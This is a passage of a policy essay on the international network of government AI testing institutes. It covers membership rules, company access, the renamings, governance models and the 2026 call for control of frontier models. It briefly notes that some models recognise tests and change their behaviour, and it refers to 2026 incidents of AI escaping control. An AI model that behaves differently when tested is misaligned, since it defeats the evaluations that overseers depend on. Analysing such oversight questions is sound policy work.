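Germany and Italy, which signed the Seoul Statement but did not become members, need a seat less because the EU AI Office represents them. If each of the EU's 27 countries followed France and took its own seat, Europe would dominate the group. By contrast, IAPS named the United Arab Emirates in 2024 as a country outside the Network whose AI development was close to the frontier.

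Regional institutes would limit the number of seats, but the EU's model is hard to copy. Its members have given the European Commission money, staff and legal powers. The African Union and ASEAN have far less authority over their members, so a joint institute in either region would probably begin as a few national teams with a shared mailbox. This arrangement could still be enough to receive alerts and score tests.

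Countries that the Network leaves out now have alternatives. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and plans to base in Shanghai. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), speakers at a dialogue that month pointed out that the agreement had no Western signatories and few African ones, and described it as more an optics exercise than a clear commitment. The United States has its own group, Pax Silica, which has 24 signatories and deals with supply chains for chips and AI.

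Neither group does the Network's work. But some participants in the Brookings dialogue expected that the two countries might split over standards for AI agents, which are the Network's next subject. A country that did not help write the Network's guidance on agents would have less reason to prefer it to a Chinese text.

### What does Kenya's membership show?

LaRivee saw Kenya's inclusion among the founders as a sign that the Network intended to admit more members from underrepresented regions. Two years later, no other country from such a region has joined. One member cannot represent all 54 African countries. Kenyans can write good tests about mobile payments and judge answers in Kiswahili, but they are no better placed than Canadians to judge answers in Yoruba or Amharic.

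Kenya's position is also weaker than its membership implies. All ten members have the same formal status, but there is no record of Kenya running a model in any joint exercise. In practice it has been closer to what IAPS calls an associate. A formal tier would describe Kenya's role more accurately, but might also make it permanent.

It would be better for Kenya to have a computing budget and one or two engineers who had trained at another institute, so that it could run its own fraud tasks instead of sending them to Singapore. A second African member would also help, because the two could check each other's work and Kenya would no longer have to represent the whole continent alone.

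### What part should companies have?

Institutes depend on companies for early access to models. Brookings reports that the American centre signed agreements on pre-release testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from 2024. These agreements are voluntary, so an institute has a reason to keep companies content.

IAPS would admit companies only as observers. They could join working groups on subjects they know best, such as how to document a model, but not groups that set the Network's priorities. They would first have to comply with the voluntary safety commitments that companies made at the White House and in Seoul. This would give companies a reason to keep their commitments, but a weak one, because most large developers can influence governments without joining a working group.

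IAPS also advised against asking companies to give the whole Network access to unreleased models. The information is sensitive, some members have weaker cybersecurity, and the EU AI Office has powers over companies that other members lack. Companies cooperate with the American and British governments partly because they operate under those countries' laws, and the Network has no such authority over them.

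Observer status carries a risk that IAPS does not discuss. A developer that helps write a test sees its questions. Companies can give useful advice on how to run a test, but members should keep the final questions to themselves.

Companies also have testing experience that the institutes could use. Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models, according to *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). An institute could help such a plan succeed by holding the results and deciding when both companies publish.

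### Evaluators and civil society

Independent evaluators have a good claim to be heard because the Network writes its guidance for them. Participants in the Brookings dialogue generally agreed that the world needs independent evaluators as well as institutes. But evaluators sell their services, often to the companies they test, and one that helped write the guidance could steer it towards its own methods. Evaluators could join project groups if they disclosed who pays them.

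The United States can already consult many outsiders through NIST's AI consortium, which has brought together more than 280 organisations, including non-profits, local governments, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI (MeriTalk, 2026). Any organisation with relevant technical capabilities can apply, and those it accepts sign a research agreement, according to CAISI. A consortium of that size would outnumber the Network's members by 28 to one, so it would make more sense as a separate forum than as a tier of membership.

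Requiring technical skill would also exclude people who know about harm. A patients' association cannot run an evaluation, but it may hear about dangerous advice from a chatbot long before an institute thinks of testing for it. The Future Society wanted civil society inside the Network to hold it accountable and represent the public. But small groups may not be able to afford years of meetings. They would probably get more from a public comment period on each draft, with published replies.

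New America's *To Ensure a Responsible AI Future, We Need Global Cooperation* (2024) proposed dialogues that run alongside the Network and include civil society, academics and business. The proposal drew on the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957 with 22 scientists from ten countries who wanted to limit nuclear risks. Scientists attended as individuals, so they could explore ideas their governments were not ready to endorse. The same format would also suit Chinese researchers whose institutions cannot join the Network. But governments can ignore its recommendations.

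### Whom would each rule of admission let in?

The proposals draw on four possible rules. Applied strictly, each would exclude somebody the Network needs or has already admitted.

| Rule | Would let in | Would keep out |
|---|---|---|
| Technical skill | China, and India if its institute can show results | Kenya, and perhaps Japan |
| Political alignment with current members | Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway | China, and perhaps India |
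| A leading AI developer at home | China; on a looser reading, the United Arab Emirates | Kenya, Australia, Singapore |
| Regional balance | India, a Latin American country, a Gulf state, a second African country | Germany, Italy and most other Europeans |

*Technical skill* is the easiest membership rule to defend because the Network does technical work, but whom it admits depends on what counts as skill. Requiring members to do their own research would exclude Japan's institute, which announced that it would do none. Kenya would qualify through its native speakers and local knowledge if members only had to supply something the others lack.

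*Political alignment* makes confidential exchange easier, but somebody has to judge it, and a member that qualified in 2024 might not qualify after its next election. This criterion would also admit several rich European countries that are already represented through the EU, and it would not help the languages and regions that the Network covers worst.

A rule limiting membership to countries with *leading developers* would bring in the governments with the most influence over how companies build AI. A strict version would admit only the United States and China, which already have their own dialogue. A looser version would keep Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, and France, which has Mistral. It would still remove Singapore, which has led or co-led all three joint exercises.

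Admitting members for *regional balance* would correct an obvious gap. Europe holds three of the ten seats, including the EU's, while Latin America, the Middle East and South Asia have none. But joining would not give a country expertise, and a country admitted to represent its region may have no authority to do so.

A single membership rule works badly because the members' joint activities vary so much. The Network could set minimal requirements for general membership and separate conditions for particular work. Any government could join if it named a responsible body, kept a contact who answers alerts and agreed to publish its testing methods. To take part in a joint test, an institute would have to run a public benchmark on an open model and explain any large difference from a reference score. Members that trust each other would continue to arrange access to sensitive findings among themselves.

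On these terms Kenya would keep its place, and India could probably join within months. Germany could join too, though it would gain little beyond what it gets through the EU. China could receive general alerts and compare public test results without seeing anything confidential. The Network could put a country that failed the practical test on a public waiting list and help it, as IOSCO did with securities regulators that lacked the necessary powers.

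The ten members would still have to agree to the change. A US objection alone would probably keep China out of even the general membership, unless heads of government pressed for its admission, as they did with the Basel Committee.

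## What mandate and leadership would let the Network last?

A single member can block a change because nobody in the Network has the authority to overrule it. The members have still stayed together for two years, partly by agreeing to attempt less. During 2025 the British institute, the American institute and then the Network itself dropped the word "safety" from their names, and each described its work more narrowly when it did.

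### Three new names in ten months

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced the first change at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, renaming the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ten days later Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the parliamentary science committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would no longer work on biased algorithms or freedom of speech, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift*. Kyle's list is broader than the magazine's description of the institute's new job as countering cyber threats.

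The institute also gained partners in the Ministry of Defence. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of AI companies, was not convinced that this would make people safer. Its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* argued that frontier models can themselves threaten national security, because they bring cyber vulnerabilities into the systems that use them.

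On 3 June 2025, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). The center stayed inside the measurement agency NIST and became the government's main contact for companies that want to test commercial AI systems, as NIST (2025) told its advisory committee that month. Lutnick said its evaluations would "focus on demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2025). They would also cover foreign influence through the AI systems of America's adversaries.

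A mandate that lists risks has to be revised whenever the risks change. The word "demonstrable" mattered because in mid-2025 there was little evidence outside laboratories of AI systems escaping human control, so an official could easily have treated that risk as out of scope. That position would be much harder to defend after the Medicare breach and the other incidents of 2026.

By the summer of 2025, the two institutes with the closest ties to leading companies had both committed to work on weapons and hacking risks. Other members had different concerns, such as how well safeguards work in Telugu or whether an agent can be tricked into sending someone's money to a stranger. All ten still shared a need to measure things properly. In December 2025 they met in San Diego and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

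The new name describes a method but not its purpose. Governments with different concerns, such as bioweapons or biased welfare systems, can therefore use the same advice on keeping logs. But a measurement network has no clear reason to warn anyone about an incident or to say that a result is alarming. The UK government did not say in its announcement whether the 2024 mission statement, with its broader plans for research and inclusion, still applied.

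### What do London and Washington want from it?

The British and American governments describe the Network in nearly the same terms. The UK government says the Network's members build "shared scientific understanding and internationally recognised approaches" to measuring advanced AI. NIST says the Network "focuses on strengthening the science that underpins AI evaluation".

The members differ about why they take part. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said that the Network's mission was to "make trust the foundation of progress", and the announcement linked trust to faster adoption of AI, new jobs and business growth. American officials see the Network partly as a way to compete with China, as their statement about countering authoritarian influence shows. These aims are compatible as long as the members write about technical matters such as sample sizes. They would be harder to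 combine if the members had to decide whether to test a Chinese model, or what to say publicly about an American one.

The two announcements also credit different countries. NIST wrote that the American centre had founded the Network and hosted the San Diego meeting, but did not mention that Britain now coordinated the Network. The British announcement featured the new role and left out the American host. Each press office may simply have been promoting its own country, but a coordinator has little authority if the member closest to most of the leading companies does not mention it in public.

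### Has American withdrawal made the Network nominal?

In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, which compares six arrangements for governing AI, Rost (2026) writes that American withdrawal from joint testing has made the Network's coordinating function "increasingly nominal".

There is some truth in this. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, the United States helped lead the 2024 pilot. But it was the only member missing from the July 2025 agent exercise, the most recent one.

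But the evidence Rost cites is too old to support the claim about the Network as it is now. It is the AI Now Institute's statement on the renaming of the British institute in February 2025. The American centre hosted the other members ten months later, and the points of agreement of February 2026 and the full guidance of July both draw heavily on American work. The American government is therefore unlikely to have abandoned the Network.

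The centre has also kept testing models at home. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), it published an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek and, in May 2026, expanded its agreements with companies, although observers had expected it to turn from safety to speeding up AI. Its leadership was less steady, as Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, reportedly lost the director's post after four days, and Chris Fall took over.

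More likely, the United States has moved from testing with the other members to writing guidance with them. Lutnick had told the centre in June 2025 to develop guidelines and help industry write voluntary standards, and a network that produces guidance on measurement helps it do both. The narrower mandate may therefore have kept the United States in the Network. Outsiders cannot be sure, because other members may have wanted the same change for their own reasons. If the United States helps run the next joint exercise, or at least contributes to the planned guidance on agents, that would be strong evidence against Rost's view.

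The other members should worry more about how easily the American position could change again. It depends on a secretary's instruction, which the next secretary can withdraw. The British position is not much firmer. Rost points out that ministers created the British institute without legislation, that its mandate shifted twice in 15 months, and that nothing would replace it if it lost political support. Rost rates its resilience as "strained", the second-lowest of four grades. That rating is one person's judgement, but the facts behind it are not in dispute. The partial safeguard is Inspect, the institute's free testing software, which other institutes could keep using if the British one closed.

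### Three ways to run a network

*Modes of Network Governance* (Provan and Kenis, 2008), a public administration paper, distinguishes three ways of leading a network. In *shared governance*, the members make decisions together and divide the administrative work. With a *lead organisation*, one member makes the main decisions and does most of the administration, while also doing its share of the network's ordinary work. A *network administrative organisation* is a separate body whose only job is to run the network. It might be a single person or an office with a director and staff.

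Provan and Kenis argue that the best choice depends on four conditions: how widely trust extends among the members, how many members there are, how far they agree on goals, and how much the network needs skills that serve it as a whole, such as editing a joint report, raising money or dealing with outsiders.

| Condition | Shared governance | Lead organisation | Separate body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | Most members trust each other | Members trust the leader more than each other | Fairly widespread, and members supervise the body |
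| Number of members | Few | Moderate | Moderate to many |
| Agreement on goals | High | Moderately low | Moderately high |
| Need for network-wide skills | Low | Moderate | High |

Four offices that know each other can settle things by phone, and a director would only get in the way. With forty offices, this would no longer work, and many of them would stop answering messages. A lead organisation can hold together members that disagree somewhat, because it makes the decisions they would otherwise argue about. But the other members may come to see the network as the leader's project and lose interest.

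The article did not test these propositions, and Provan's earlier research was largely on local health and social services. Government offices on five continents may behave differently. For instance, a mental health clinic that ignores its network may lose city funding, but no single body funds or supervises all ten AI safety institutes.

At the moment, the Network best fits the conditions for a lead organisation. It has ten members, which is a moderate number. Trust is uneven, since the British and American institutes have tested unreleased models together and most other pairs have not. The members agree on methods but less on what the methods are for. Writing guidance takes some shared editing but little else. If the members also wanted a duty rota for alerts, reference results and a training course, they would need many more skills in common, and a separate body would become the better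 choice.

*A rotating chair.* This option is the closest to shared governance. The United States became the "inaugural chair" in 2024, according to ANSI, which suggests that a second was expected. Rotation would give every member a turn at setting priorities, and Kenya or Korea might take more interest in a network it was about to lead. With one-year terms, though, a member would wait up to nine years for its turn, and each handover would lose some knowledge of what the members had promised one another. The work would also burden some members much more than others. Three full-time people are about 3% of the British institute's technical staff but 13% of Japan's whole institute.

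Chairs can also use their powers against other members. The G20's presidency rotates each year, and the Trump administration announced that it would not invite South Africa to the 2026 summit, when the United States holds the presidency. The Network's members could reduce this risk by letting the chair arrange meetings but not decide who attends. They could also have the previous, current and next chairs work together, as the G20 does, so that each new chair can build on earlier work.

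Britain became Network Coordinator in December 2025 and in practice acts as a lead organisation, though without the title. It has the largest published budget of the ten members and staff who can write technical guidance. It also led the drafting of the document published in July 2026, which is a good record for seven months. But the British government did not say how long the role would last, what the coordinator may decide alone, or how the other members could replace it.

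Britain also has diplomatic ambitions. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, wants to broker a global agreement on AI during Britain's coming G20 presidency, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). In November Britain agreed with Norway to cooperate on AI security and international governance, in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These efforts could bring the institutes' work to leaders who would otherwise never hear of it, but they could also make American officials suspect that a technical document from London is the first draft of a treaty. The coordinator should probably keep diplomacy and technical work in separate offices and let another member check the technical texts before they go out.

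Appointing a deputy coordinator would protect the Network more than lengthening the coordinator's term. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that the coordinator's government cuts its institute or loses interest. The chance of avoiding this for five years is 59% (0.9⁵). If a deputy with the same, independent risk is ready to step in, the chance that both fail in the same year is 1%, and the chance of getting through five years rises to 95% (0.99⁵). The real gain would be smaller because governments influence each other's attitudes to AI, so the risks are not independent. Choosing a deputy from a different region and political setting would preserve more of the gain. Singapore is the obvious candidate because it has led or co-led every joint exercise.

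A permanent secretariat would keep the records, edit the reports and remind members of what they had agreed, whoever held the chair. If four staff cost £400,000 a year, an equal share would be £40,000 per member, which is less than 0.1% of the British institute's budget and about 0.5% of the American centre's. Cost is therefore a weak objection, although even a small payment to an international office can be a political problem.

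A permanent secretariat could be a serious problem in Washington. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organisations. The Network was not on the list, and five weeks later NIST announced the Network's points of agreement. A group with no headquarters, fees or director gives its opponents little to attack. An existing institution could provide the secretariat at less risk, as the Bank for International Settlements does for the Basel Committee. A member could also do so, as Canada's Competition Bureau has long done for the International Competition Network, which has never had a permanent secretariat of its own.

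Provan and Kenis expected that networks that change how they are governed would move from shared governance towards a lead member or a separate body more often than the reverse. The AI safety institutes seem to be following this path. They could take the next step cheaply if the British coordinator funded a small office of two clerks working for all ten members, and the members set a date to decide whether to keep, move or enlarge it.

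### Why do international bodies die?

*Death of International Organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2020) examined 561 intergovernmental organisations created since 1815 and found that more than a third had ceased to exist, despite the reputation such organisations have for lasting forever.

That share is not the Network's own chance of dying, because the organisations had very different lengths of time in which to fail. One founded in 1820 had to survive two world wars that one founded in 2005 never faced. It is more useful to know what distinguishes the survivors. In a second study, *What Kills International Organisations?* (2021), Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that external shocks such as wars and economic crises were a leading immediate cause of death. New organisations, those with few members and those without centralised structures were more likely to succumb.

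The Network has all three weaknesses. It is two years old, has ten members and has no central staff. On these findings alone, it would probably be among the first institutions to fail in a serious crisis between its members, such as a trade war between the United States and the EU.

Survival may be a poor measure of an organisation's success, however. Julia Gray's *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018) classified international economic organisations by whether they still pursued their goals. About 52% were alive, 10% were dead, and 38% were what Gray called zombies, which still held meetings and employed people but made little progress towards their mandates. Organisations did better if their secretariats had some autonomy and could attract good staff.

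A network without a treaty seems especially likely to drift in this way, because drifting, unlike dissolution, requires no decision. Each institute could keep sending a junior official to an annual meeting because staying away would look rude. The Network is alive by Gray's standard, as it published two substantial documents in 2026. A year with meetings but no test, guidance or shared data would be a reason to worry, and outsiders could easily notice it.

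Maria Debre and Hylke Dijkstra (2021), in *Institutional Design for a Post-Liberal Order*, found that organisations with larger bureaucracies tended to survive longer. They argue that officials whose jobs depend on an organisation can find new tasks for it and defend it when governments lose interest. Another possible explanation is that governments give more staff to the organisations they already value. Survival is not always good for the public, since the same officials may keep a useless organisation going.

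This research mainly concerns formal organisations, while the Network resembles what Felicity Vabulas and Duncan Snidal (2013) called an *informal intergovernmental organisation* in *Organization without Delegation*. Such an organisation has an explicit shared purpose that is not set out in a treaty, a known list of member states and regular meetings, but no independent secretariat. The G7 and G20 are examples, as *International AI Institutions*, a review of proposals for new AI bodies, also notes. The Network fits the definition except that its members are offices rather than states. Vabulas and Snidal treat networks of lower-level officials as a related but separate type.

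They argue that states choose between the two forms according to what they need.

| States prefer an informal body when they want | States prefer a formal body when they want |
|---|---|
| Freedom to change course | Commitments that bind the others |
| Close control over their own information | Information that all members hold in common |
| A quick start | Lower costs over many years |
| Little bureaucracy | Staff who can carry out decisions |
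| A way to handle a crisis or great uncertainty | A way to manage routine problems |

In 2024 the institutes' needs were nearly all in the left-hand column. Nobody knew which tests would matter in two years, companies had shared secrets with some governments but not others, and the leaders wanted something to announce. Some of the institutes' needs have since moved to the right-hand column. Running the same tests in ten languages on each new model and answering an alert line are both routine work. An informal body can do this work, but it has to find the staff and persuade the members again each year.

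The Network's lack of a treaty therefore makes it easier both to neglect and to revive. The United States could skip the agent exercise and host a meeting five months later without giving notice, renegotiating anything or losing its seat. A state that leaves a treaty organisation has usually made its departure a public dispute, and later governments may need a parliament's consent to rejoin. So the Network will probably go through quiet periods when it looks finished, then recover.

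Two other bodies without treaties have fared differently. Antitrust officials from 14 jurisdictions founded the International Competition Network in 2001, and it now has well over a hundred member agencies. Fifteen founding members launched the Global Partnership on AI in 2020 to support research on responsible AI, but in 2024 its members folded it into the AI work of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The antitrust agencies had cases every week in which a foreign counterpart could help, while the partnership's experts mostly wrote reports, and the OECD was already writing reports on AI. If the Network produces only guidance, a standards body or the OECD could absorb it in the same way, though that might be no great loss as long as the testing continued.

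### The call for control of frontier models

A group of political leaders wants to go well beyond measurement. The presidency of Finland published their appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, on 21 September 2026. The leaders ask companies to accept mandatory pre-deployment testing by qualified evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents and give countries in all regions access to trusted evaluation. They also ask UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.

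Some press coverage made this last request sound firmer than it was. Stanciuc, for example, wrote that the new body would verify compliance. The original says it should be able to "enable verification", which might only mean supplying methods and training to national governments' inspectors. The leaders also committed only to exploring the idea.

Counts of the signatories differ as well. The official text launched with 22 names, from 20 countries and the European Commission. The President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026) also gives 22 leaders and 20 countries. Finland appears twice because its president and prime minister both signed. The countries were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United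 Arab Emirates. A day later Stanciuc counted 21 countries and the Commission, and in October Komaitis's *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (2026) put the number at more than 30. The call stayed open to others, so later counts could be higher and still be correct.

Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the EU (through the Commission's president) were on the launch list. The Network's other five members, France, Japan, Korea, Britain and the United States, were not. France, Japan and Britain did sign the Paris Call for AI safety and security, which the Élysée published seven weeks later. Canada was the only member on both lists at their launch. A coordinator who tried to turn either text into a mandate for the Network would therefore start without the support of half the members or more.

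### Should there be a central body?

One argument for a central body is that a voluntary network cannot hold all companies and countries to the same limits. If a company in one country slows down to make its models safer, its competitors abroad may overtake it, and a government that imposes strict tests may drive developers elsewhere. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies have urged the US government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI research, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. They argued that no company or country can slow down alone and wanted governments to develop the tools for doing it together, though they did not ask for a pause.

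A distributed network also leaves no institute responsible for warning governments. In the Medicare case, no institute had a duty to pass a warning on to Australia. If a new model crossed a dangerous threshold, any of ten institutes might notice, and each might reasonably assume that another would tell governments. A body whose job is to convene states would at least know that it was responsible for telling them.

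Cameron Kerry and three co-authors, writing for Brookings in 2025, thought it premature to consolidate AI governance, although the UN's secretary-general and OpenAI's founders had called for an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). They doubted that any single government or institution would have the capacity to govern a general-purpose technology that changes so quickly. Several overlapping bodies can try different approaches, so that they don't all make the same mistake. Some will fail, which they saw as a kind of natural experiment. They also expected the deepest cooperation to come from like-minded countries, because a body that includes both the United States and China has less common ground.

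The Network's own history offers some support for this. The agent exercise went ahead without the Americans because nine other members could do the work. If a single international agency had been running it with American funding, the exercise might have stopped.

Komaitis supports the call's demands for testing and common standards but has doubts about the institution. His model is the internet, which has no governing authority. One organisation develops the technical standards, regional registries distribute the numbers that identify machines, and another body coordinates domain names. He would similarly build expertise in many countries and connect it, so that an evaluation in London is comparable with one in Nairobi. He argues that governments depend on companies for the evidence they need to regulate those companies. A global overseer would not solve this problem if it had to rely on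 the same few sources.

The internet is an imperfect guide. A computer network that ignores the common protocols cannot connect to the rest, so its owner has a strong reason to follow them. But an AI company can sell a model that no institute has tested, and may get to market sooner by doing so. Komaitis acknowledges that AI is far more concentrated than the internet was. Kerry and his co-authors add that engineers had to retrofit the internet for security and privacy after it had spread, which could be too late for highly capable AI.

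Verification is the hardest part of the case for a central body. IAEA inspectors can count centrifuges and detect traces of uranium. Rost argues that nothing comparable exists for an AI model's abilities, because an evaluation can show that a model has an ability but cannot prove that it lacks one. Suppose an inspector tries 1,000 times to get a model to design a weapon and fails each time. Statistically, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (3 ÷ 1,000), and at that rate someone who tried 10,000 times might succeed about 30 times. This calculation also assumes that the model behaves normally during the inspection, but some models can recognise a test and change their behaviour.

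Inspectors could still verify things that are easier to observe, such as how much computing power a company used for training, whether it ran the tests it promised, and how well it guards its models. These checks would miss some dangers, but nuclear inspections do too, and governments still find those inspections worth having. A treaty also wouldn't settle the matter for good, because states can leave. The treaty that underlies nuclear safeguards lets a state withdraw on 90 days' notice, and Rost notes that North Korea withdrew in 2003.

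The two sides are closer than the word "overseer" suggests. Komaitis wants institutes to be accredited before they handle the most advanced systems, which requires a central body to decide who qualifies. The Finnish and Norwegian leaders want expertise in every region, which no headquarters could supply alone. *International AI Institutions* raises the possibility of a new organisation that steers the work of many existing ones without absorbing them, which would suit both sides. It also reports a warning from the scholar Huw Roberts that AI governance may be too immature for a body like the UN's climate panel, which came after almost two decades of international scientific assessments.

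The main disagreement is over who should have authority over companies and states, and the Network is a poor candidate. If the institutes had to judge whether companies complied with international rules, companies that now share unreleased models voluntarily would have a reason to stop. The United States would probably leave as well, and the Network would lose its easiest access to those companies. A separate political body could judge compliance instead, using methods the institutes had written and tested.

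The members could prepare for such a body with a modest addition to their mandate. Each institute would agree to tell its own government when a test showed that a model had crossed a threshold the members had defined in advance. It would also tell the other nine members that it had done so, but would not have to give details. Governments would remain free to do nothing, but they could no longer claim that they had not been told. If states later set up an institution to act on such findings, it would not have to wait two decades for the evidence.
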